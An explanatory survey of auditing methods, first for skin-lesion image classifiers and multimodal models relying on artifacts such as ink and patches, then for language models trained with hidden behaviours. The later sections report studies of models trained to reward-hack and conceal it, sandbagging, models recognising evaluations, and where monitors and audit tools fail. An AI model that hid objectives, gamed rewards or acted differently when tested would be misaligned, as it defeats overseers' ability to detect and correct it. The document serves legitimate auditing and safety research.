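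The parts of the study share much of their data. The generator learned from all 584 melanomas in ISIC 2020, including the 85 used to test the classifiers, although the researchers found no sign that it was copying them. The audit of the HAM10000 classifiers tested whether the findings apply to other classifiers, but it used the same generator, so an error in how the generator draws pigmentation would affect every result.

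The researchers wrote the rules for the matched controls after the first failure, but before the results they were used to judge. They did not register these rules with an outside body. They printed a digital fingerprint of them, which identifies the text but can't prove when it was written. They devised the standardised margin and the analysis of side effects after seeing results. To find out how well the margin works, another team would need to apply it to new controls with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

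### Checks for an artifact audit

An auditor could adapt the design to rulers, which are much easier to label than veils:

1. Lodge the pass rule with someone outside the team before the first run, including the cut-off for the margin and the minimum number of pairs.
2. Pair images with and without rulers that have the same diagnosis and come from the same clinic, with lesions of similar size and colour. Train several networks of different designs to tell the two groups apart.
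3. Have a second person or program label the pairs, and check that they are still balanced under the new labels. Choose the concept images for TCAV with labels that played no part in building the controls.
4. Measure what else changes when software adds or removes a ruler, such as colour, sharpness or the visible area of the lesion, before showing the edited images to any classifier.
5. Train at least 20 null classifiers on shuffled labels, using the same designs as the classifier under audit, and run the whole audit on them.
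6. Divide effects by the standard deviation of each classifier's logits on real images. Report the margin over the next largest effect as well as the rank.
7. Run TCAV in a layer with nonlinear steps after it, confirm that the rates differ between images, and try the software on a toy example with an obvious answer.
8. Add a control trained on images in which rulers and large lesions still occur together. Use paired photographs to measure how much it relies on each, then check whether regression or TCAV gives the same answer.

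## Auditing multimodal models that classify skin lesions

The classifiers in the audits so far were built only to label images. A large multimodal model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, takes any mixture of text and images and produces text. It acts as a skin lesion classifier only when someone gives it a photograph of a lesion and a question about it. Developers rarely publish the training data for these models, so an auditor usually cannot count how often ink appeared with melanoma.

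The auditor also has to decide what counts as the output. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can give it an unfinished sentence such as "this lesion is" and compare the probabilities of "benign" and "malignant". Without that access, the auditor has to interpret a written answer, which may be hedged or a refusal. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) used a second language model to sort such answers into malignant, benign and ambiguous.

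### A classifier that depends on its prompt

Adding labelled examples to the prompt can change a model's classifications without changing its weights. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DDI photographs of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I–II) and dark skin (types V–VI). The models called more lesions malignant when more of the examples were malignant. When the malignant examples came mostly from one skin group, the models predicted malignancy more often for that group, by up to about 30 percentage points.

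Balancing the examples did not solve the problem. GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for the two groups without examples, but roughly 10 percentage points more often for dark skin with balanced examples. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of malignant predictions that are correct, rose for dark skin and fell for light skin. This happened whether the examples showed dark skin, light skin or both. The test set had only about 13 malignant lesions per group, so the size of the change is uncertain. The researchers could not look inside the models to find the cause.

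A single sentence in the prompt may also affect a model's diagnosis. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 656 DDI images and varied only what the prompt said about skin type. Stating the correct type did not significantly improve accuracy. When the prompt described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, ChatGPT more often left the correct diagnosis of a malignant lesion out of its top three (paired odds ratio 5.0, p = 0.043). Gemini showed no significant change. The published figures imply that ChatGPT dropped the correct diagnosis for 10 of 97 malignant lesions and added it for 2. The researchers submitted each prompt once, so ordinary variation between answers could explain part of the difference.

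An audit result therefore applies to a model and a prompt together. The examples in a prompt might even create a shortcut. If all the malignant examples show ink, the model may treat ink as a sign of malignancy in the next image, even if nothing in its training linked the two.

### Ranking thousands of words

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, introduced a white-box method for finding out what a model responds to under a given prompt. Visual Concept Ranking, or VCR, extends concept activation vectors to thousands of concepts that nobody has labelled by hand:

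1. Collect a few hundred images and a long list of words. The researchers used lists of up to 20,000 common English words, with dermatology terms added.
2. Score every image for every word with OpenCLIP, a program that turns images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the two match. The score *Y*<sub>*ik*</sub> of image *i* for word *k* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
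3. Put each image into the prompt, run the multimodal model, and record its activations *a*<sub>*i*</sub> at the last token (a word or part of a word) before the answer.
4. For each word, fit a linear regression that predicts the OpenCLIP scores from the activations. The regression penalises large weights because there are more activations than images, so many sets of weights would otherwise fit perfectly. The weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept direction *v*<sub>*k*</sub>.
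5. Calculate how fast the model's score for "malignant", *S*, changes as the activations move along *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, and average over the *N* images.
6. Repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.

The result for word *k* is:

ψ<sub>*k*</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∇*S*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *v*<sub>*k*</sub>

*S* is the average log-probability of the tokens that make up "malignant". If the model splits the word into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, *S* is (ln 0.1 + ln 0.9)/2, or −1.20. VCR averages the rates of change instead of counting how many are positive, so its scores cannot get stuck at 0 or 1 as TCAV scores can.

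The gradients ∇*S* are the same for every word the auditor tests, so each extra word needs only another regression and a multiplication. Going from 500 to 20,000 words added 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card.

Testing so many words at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce many false alarms, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of words. For 20,000 words, the p-value must be below 0.0000025. This is less strict than it looks. Resampling the same images adds no new evidence, but with enough repeats, even a tiny average will meet the threshold. As with TCAV, repeating the test does not remove errors caused by correlations in the audit set.

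### Known-answer tests with coloured shapes

The researchers first tested VCR on OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model with about four billion parameters. They trained it to label simple drawings as "positive" or "negative". The drawings varied in eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. For each pair, the researchers used five levels of correlation with the label and ten training sets per level. They measured a feature's effect as the difference in the average probability of "positive" between drawings with and without it, using 200 drawings with balanced features.

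Across all 800 comparisons, VCR scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects, so they accounted for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs. For the other two, which concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom), the scores had no significant positive correlation with the effects. An auditor who suspects that the position of a mark matters would do better with an attribution map.

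The researchers also had to change some of the words. For striped and solid rectangles, the words they expected were not significant, so they used "bars" and "cube" from the top of the list instead. For hollow and filled shapes, they used "loops" and "spots". Choosing words after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass, and an auditor who checked only "striped" would have missed the feature.

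A second test used audit images with a misleading correlation. During training, feature A appeared in every positive drawing and no negative ones, while feature B appeared in 10% of the positive drawings and 90% of the negative ones. In the audit images, B appeared in 80% of the positive drawings and 20% of the negative ones. Training gave the model evidence that B indicated "negative", but in the audit images B usually accompanied "positive" outputs.

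VCR gave B a negative score, which the researchers counted as correct, in 92% of 60 trained models. A purely correlational method, which compared OpenCLIP's scores with the model's outputs, did so in 18%. The correlational method had done slightly better than VCR in the first test, where the audit images had no misleading correlation. Its results are less noisy because it does not have to estimate a concept direction from a small number of images.

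The 92% figure may be too high. Feature A was enough to label every training drawing correctly, so some of the models may have ignored B, and the correct score would then be about zero. VCR's false alarm rate is also unknown, because the researchers did not count how many of the 10,000 words in these tests passed the significance threshold without affecting the output.

### Ink labelled as tattoos and bleeding

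Janizek and colleagues then looked for an open model that behaved as GPT-4o had in the earlier experiments. They chose OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which also got better on dark skin and worse on light skin when the prompt contained examples. They ran VCR four times, on DDI images of light skin and of dark skin, each with and without examples in the prompt.

In all three runs other than light skin with examples, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both were among the words that most increased the score for "malignant". (Purpura and petechiae are spots caused by bleeding under the skin.) The researchers saw blue and purple ink markings in the images that best matched these words. OpenCLIP had apparently matched the ink to the closest words on the list. The two words probably reflect one finding, because words with similar scores across the images also get similar concept directions.

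The researchers then predicted that purple marks would raise the score for "malignant" on dark skin under both prompts, but on light skin only when the prompt had no examples. To test this, they generated pictures of light and dark skin with Gemini 3 and drew four purple dots at random positions on each. The prompt with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign DDI photographs, balanced by skin type. The results matched the prediction in all four conditions.

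The edit confirmed that purple dots can change this model's output, and that the effect depends on both the prompt and the skin type. An auditor who tested only images of light skin, with examples in the prompt, would have wrongly cleared the model.

But the edit did not show that ink changes the model's diagnosis of a lesion, because the generated pictures contained no lesions. The model may have responded to a dark purple dot because it was the most lesion-like object on otherwise plain skin. Brown dots of the same size would have been a useful control.

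The researchers also measured only the probability of "malignant", not that of "benign". If the dots raised the probability of "malignant" from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of "benign" from 0.20 to 0.45, the model would favour "benign" despite the higher score for "malignant". A stronger test would add ink beside real lesions and compare the probabilities of the two words.

The experiment also does not explain why accuracy differs between skin types. The researchers suggest that ink may be distributed differently among the examples of light and dark skin. They could test this by adding or removing ink in the examples while keeping the diagnoses fixed, then checking whether the difference in accuracy changes.

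VCR also produced a finding that would be hard to see in an attribution map, because it concerns the whole background. In OpenFlamingo-4B, the words "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the score for "malignant"; "hair" matched pictures of scalps. Generated pictures of faces and scalps also got lower scores than pictures of plain skin. The researchers say that identical lesions got lower predictions on a face or scalp, but according to their description of the images, none of the generated pictures had lesions. The part of the body can also be legitimate evidence, since some skin cancers are more common in some places than others.

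### MONET and audits from outputs alone

VCR needs gradients, which developers of commercial models do not provide, but an auditor can use MONET (short for medical concept retriever) with only a classifier's outputs. According to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), researchers there and at Stanford trained MONET on over 100,000 dermatology images paired with text from articles and textbooks. Like OpenCLIP, MONET scores how well an image matches a phrase. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes it as a tool for inspecting datasets and other classifiers, not for diagnosis.

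Chanwoo Kim and colleagues applied MONET to the ISIC archive and found that lesions with orange stickers were mostly benign. Kim suggested that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. If so, the link between stickers and benign lesions comes from the patients' age.

To audit a classifier, MONET's developers group similar test images and use MONET to find which concepts distinguish groups with many errors from similar groups with few. In an early version of the work, they ran 100 trials in which they trained classifiers on images where a known feature, such as crusting, appeared only with malignant lesions, then tested them on images with the opposite pattern. MONET ranked the known feature first for at least one error-prone group in 59% of trials, and in the top three in 89%. A general image-text model without dermatology training did so in 27% and 66%.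 Each trial had about 20 error-prone groups, so some of these matches probably occurred by chance.

MONET relies on correlations between concepts and a classifier's outputs or errors. Janizek and colleagues based the correlational method in their shape tests on MONET, and the same misleading correlations could affect a MONET audit. If a commercial model's training data is unknown, an auditor cannot tell whether the audit set has the same correlations as that data, and would need to confirm any finding with edited or rephotographed images.

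### Describing patches without being told about them

With both VCR and MONET, someone has to supply the list of concepts. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, instead trained a multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write its own. The model writes 16 descriptions of each training image. A separate program of the same type as OpenCLIP then scores each description *c* by how much better it matches its own image *x* than the other images in the batch:

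*R*(*c*, *x*) = ln [ exp(*t*<sub>*c*</sub> · *v*<sub>*x*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> exp(*t*<sub>*c*</sub> · *v*<sub>*x*′</sub>/τ) ]

Here *t*<sub>*c*</sub> is the vector for the description, *v*<sub>*x*</sub> is the vector for the image, τ is a constant (0.07), and the sum covers every image in the batch, including *x*. A description such as "brown skin lesion" fits most dermoscopic images, so it gets a low score. "Green circular patch" gets a high score if the image has a patch and few others in the batch do. The researchers trained the model over ten rounds to prefer its higher-scoring descriptions.

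The model was trained on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals, and nobody had given it the names of any artifacts. When the researchers ran it on 29,967 ISIC images, its descriptions still included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

Xiang and colleagues then used these concepts to clean a training set. Their linear classifier predicted the diagnosis from how well an image matched each concept. To select the concepts that indicated patches automatically, they used labels showing which images came from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with coloured patches. The multimodal model had generated those concepts without artifact labels. An auditor without labels would have to read through the concepts, though the ones describing patches would be easy to recognise.

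The filter flagged 6,463 images for removal. Of these, 95.5% came from SONIC (precision), and the filter flagged 83.4% of all SONIC images (recall). The researchers retrained the classifier on the remaining images and inserted patches into malignant test images that it had classified correctly. The patches caused errors in 59.9% of these images, compared with 74.9% for the original classifier.

The patches therefore still reversed most of the correct diagnoses, perhaps partly because the filter missed some patches. If the filter's precision and recall apply to the training set, about 1,200 SONIC images remained in it.

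Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to patches. Nearly all the removed images were benign, so malignant lesions made up a larger share of the remaining images, and a classifier trained on them would be less likely to call any lesion benign. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would show how much this contributed. The two error rates come from different sets of images, because the two classifiers correctly classified different malignant lesions before the patches were added.

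| | VCR | MONET | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the audited model | Activations and gradients | Outputs | None, because it describes the images |
| Source of the concepts | A list of up to 20,000 words | A list of medical terms and artifacts | Descriptions written by a multimodal model |
| What it identifies | Directions that raise or lower the output | Concepts that accompany certain outputs or errors | Features that distinguish some images from others |
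| Follow-up test | Purple dots on generated skin without lesions | Test images with the training correlation reversed | Patches inserted into malignant images |

### The gap in tests of commercial models

The VCR skin lesion audit tested small, open multimodal models with three and four billion parameters. When the prompt contained examples, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and GPT-4o both became more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin, but possibly for different reasons. The ink finding therefore may not apply to GPT-4o or its successors.

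Researchers tested newer commercial models in 2026, but only through their inputs and outputs, and mainly by changing text. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, found that Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly classified 58% to 62% of unaltered dermoscopic images, but almost none when a misleading word was present. The lesion evidently did not determine those answers, but a model misled by a written word may still ignore an ink line. There appears to be no published test of ink, rulers or patches on these models.

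Without access to a multimodal model's weights, an auditor could still test whether ink changes its classifications by submitting photographs of the same lesions with and without ink. The auditor could use several prompts, some with examples and some without, and repeat each query to measure how much the answers vary when the photograph and prompt stay the same. But the auditor would have to choose the artifacts in advance, because only someone with access to the activations could use a method like VCR to search for others.

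## Finding hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers also run known-answer tests on language models. They train a behaviour into a model, confirm that the model shows it, and ask an auditor who hasn't been told what it is to find it. The behaviour is often a tendency across many replies, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, so the auditor may have no single feature to add or remove, as they would with an ink line in a skin image.

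### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective when questioned. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found the objective.

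Two of the tools in that study only change how the auditor prompts the model. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. With text completion, it continues raw text outside any chat. Both may bring out information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that tools that read activations also helped.

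Access to the training data can also make such an audit easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited the same reward-hacking model using automated auditors and a tool that translates activations into English. Auditors with the tool found the root cause more often than those without it, and could succeed without the training data, unlike the auditors in earlier work.

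Four teams are too few to estimate how well such audits work. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The teams also cannot repeat the test, because they now know the answer. In another auditing game, reported in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

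### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated auditor, which can start afresh as often as needed. Their benchmark, released in February 2026, has 14 behaviours, including favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri's team trained each behaviour into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, using different methods, which gave 56 models.

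Two of the four copies learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other two learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected these admissions, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They used ordinary supervised training for one copy in each pair and a method called KTO for the other. KTO also treats the original admissions as examples to avoid, and it made admissions rarer.

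Before the audits, the researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour. All 56 models showed their hidden behaviours more often than the original Llama did. This check serves the same purpose as inserting a planted artifact into new images after training.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under audit in all 13 set-ups, and it had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 per set-up.

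| Tool added to plain chat | Audits in which one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the auditor writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated program that acts out test scenarios | 30.9% |
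| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The three best tools are all black-box, and they did well only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

These percentages measure only sensitivity, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour. The scoring also did not penalize an auditor for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. Llama models trained on ordinary conversations and then given the same concealment training could serve the same purpose as null classifiers in a skin lesion audit. They would be imperfect controls, because the original Llama has its own quirks.

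### How the training method changed the results

The 58.0% success rate for text completion averages very different results. On the models that learned from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. Those figures imply an average of about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. The tool probably did better on the first group because those models learned their behaviour from raw text, which is also what text completion produces. The auditor may have been reading something close to the training documents, which name the behaviour explicitly. There would be no such documents for a behaviour that arose by accident.

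The benchmark also included five white-box tools:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a long learned list.
- The logit lens reads activations from a middle layer as if they were the model's final prediction of the next word.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- The two steering tools add a direction to the activations and show the auditor how the reply changes. One direction came from comparing honest with dishonest replies, and the other from comparing replies whose opening words invited an admission with ordinary ones.

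| Training data | Concealment training | White-box tools compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Supervised | About 34% for both |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

These averages slightly understate how well the other white-box tools did, because honesty steering did badly everywhere. In the first row it scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other steering tool did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit with any kind of training.

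A sparse autoencoder did make a large difference in one case. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, the researchers chose this example from 672 combinations of model and tool, and it involves one of the 12 models they had used to refine their tools. On the same model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools in 15.

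In the benchmark's other showcase, by contrast, none of the white-box tools helped the auditor find the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write messages as a user did help. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies. This tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the copy trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the copy trained on conversations.

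### Why the evidence often went unused

Several tools produced good evidence that did not lead to a correct guess. One reason is that the auditor barely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Automatic prompts helped because the auditor no longer had to decide whether to use a tool or what to enter.

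Other tools distracted the auditor. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and auditors who read summaries of its transcripts questioned the model roughly a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of the auditors with summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which auditors with plain chat almost never raised. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, auditors with summaries found the hidden behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat. They did better with the model that agrees with users who are wrong, finding the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. Honesty steering did more harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated those faults.

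The auditor also sometimes failed to infer the hidden behaviour from a relevant clue. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

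Image models have the same gap, since maps can contain traces of a planted artifact that viewers do not notice. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might close some of the gap in language models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such an auditor to choose and use tools better, so the low scores are partly due to the auditor and not just the tools.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. They used a procedure called CHIVE, which takes edits to the prompt as its source of truth:

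1. Give the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviours and write a yes-or-no question that detects each one in a single response.
3. Have it edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have it judge several times, independently, whether the experiments support its explanation, and discard the weak cases.

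When explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, said in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the auditor renamed the two parameters *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The model therefore relied on the names "max" and "min", by the same definition of reliance used for ink on skin.

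The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by no more than 15. If the true rates before and after the edit are *p* and *q*, the standard error of the measured change is:

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/30 + *q*(1 − *q*)/30]

This is at most about 13 points, so a change of 50 points is unlikely to occur by chance, but an edit with a moderate effect could sometimes be classed as ineffective. The researchers reduced that problem by repeating each experiment and keeping only the results that recurred.

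They then asked a language model to predict the outcome of each edit without running it. The predictor always saw the conversation and a description of the edit. In some versions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the activation translator from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 edits for Gemma:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
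|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With activation translator | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more calls to each tool. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings but found no improvement.

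### Descriptions without causes

The activation translator, which its developers call a natural language autoencoder, consists of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation *h* into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that its researchers treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because they cannot check directly what an activation encodes. Training reduces the average squared error between *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, and the researchers report quality as:

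share explained = 1 − average(‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / average(‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The finished translators scored 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well by listing what the activation encodes, but the formula does not reward it for stating which of those things the model relies on.

Karvonen and colleagues found this omission. They took 479 edits that changed the model's behaviour and searched the translated activations for any statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They found one for 3 of the 479 edits (0.6%). The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones, but adding them to the predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001. The hints mostly repeated information already available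 to the predictor from the conversation.

The translated descriptions of Gemma's activations sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma requested the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that the default did not matter. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

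The test allowed the tools to read activations but not to change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. It therefore provides little evidence about tools that intervene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translator to intervene on a model writing a rhyming couplet. They edited a description of the model's activations to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. Because only the activations were changed and the prompt stayed the same, this is evidence that the model relied on them.

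Planted behaviours may be easier to see in activations than natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave content in the activations that doesn't come from the prompt. An auditor looking for a secret word can list the concepts active at the start of a reply and pick out the one that doesn't appear in the conversation. In the randomNum example, the cause was in the prompt, so there was no unexplained concept for an auditor to notice. This would explain why the same kinds of tool did well in auditing games but not here.

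### Tools as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of these tools reply that an auditor should use them to find possible causes, then test those causes by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their translator is suited to this. It often gets details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, but claims it repeats across neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

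In their best example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in a foreign language.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older language models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for each behaviour with each model. Opus 4.5 had the most difficulty with the language-switching case, where its first guess was correct in 3 attempts and one of its first three was correct in 6. The test covered only four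 behaviours, and people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which could have contained hints.

Karvonen and colleagues disagree with AuditBench less than it seems. They start with a strange behaviour that someone has already noticed, and a capable model can often guess why it happens, whereas the auditor in AuditBench has to discover that the behaviour exists. They accept that activation-reading tools can help with discovery, and with scanning large numbers of conversations for something odd. The same difference applies in skin lesion audits, where testing for a ruler is much easier than noticing that a bluish tint might matter.

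### Monitoring without a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards uses that do not require a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed mainly to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving workable, although a complete account has been difficult to achieve. Anthropic already uses these tools as the basis for some of its production model monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

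A monitor can be useful even if it detects a signal that the model does not rely on, as long as the signal continues to appear with the bad behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result.

Reliability matters a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Explaining each alarm would help people sort them, which returns to the question that CHIVE tested.

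### Skin images and language models compared

| | Skin lesion classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the feature | An object or property in one image, such as ink or a blue tint | A word or instruction in a prompt, or a tendency across many prompts |
| Editing it alone | An auditor can draw ink and wipe it off, but software that removes an object has to invent skin | An auditor can replace exact words, but this may change the meaning of the rest; no edit to a prompt removes a tendency |
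| Who can recognise it | Most annotators for rulers and patches; dermatologists, with less agreement, for clinical features | No established group of experts; researchers mostly use other language models as judges |
| Origin | Researchers can plant artifacts or study those already in the images | AuditBench planted its behaviours; CHIVE used natural ones |
| Recognition of a test | Edited images may look unfamiliar to the network, but nobody has trained it to treat audits differently | Models often state that they may be in a test |

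An edit to text can change more than intended, even though renaming a parameter leaves no blurred edge as editing a photograph can. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated editor and still discarded about one claim in ten because the edit had changed more than one thing, and roughly another one in eight because the result did not recur. They had already dropped many claims whose cause was vague. The remaining cases are the ones most like ink marks in dermatology photographs, where a single identifiable feature makes a large difference. Their negative result also held when they put the discarded claims back.

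The lack of expert readers is harder to make up for. Two people can look at a photograph and agree that it contains a ruler, but in AuditBench one language model generated the scenarios, another decided whether the behaviour had occurred, and a third decided whether the auditor's guess was close enough. If these models shared a misunderstanding, it would be hard to detect from the scores. Skin lesion studies have a similar problem when one network's labels define both the controls and the concepts, because that network's mistakes can spread through the study.

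Unlike a skin lesion classifier, a language model can also answer questions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own responses, and it learned to do so about as accurately as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But Llama-3.1-8B did just as well when trained on the same data about Qwen. Qwen had apparently learned facts about its behaviour that another model could also learn, and the researchers found no sign that it drew on its own internal state. An auditor should therefore treat a model's answers about itself as predictions to check.

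### Models that recognise a test

An audit gives misleading results if the model behaves differently because it is being audited. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in December 2026 that this is now a practical concern. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

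This figure does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, just as finding that a network encodes ink does not show that the network relies on it. To establish reliance, an auditor would have to change the signs of a test, keep the task the same, and measure whether the behaviour changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translated activations mentioned a test more often on evaluation prompts than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote those prompts to be more realistic. This supports using the translations to measure whether a model recognises a test, though no one can observe that recognition directly. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a 26% rate of such mentions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems.

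Models' written output is becoming a less complete record of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

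If written reasoning becomes less useful, tools that read activations become more important, and so does keeping their output accurate. Dubach warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations could teach it to satisfy the reader. Similarly, when image classifiers were trained to produce better attribution maps, the maps improved more than the classifiers' behaviour did.

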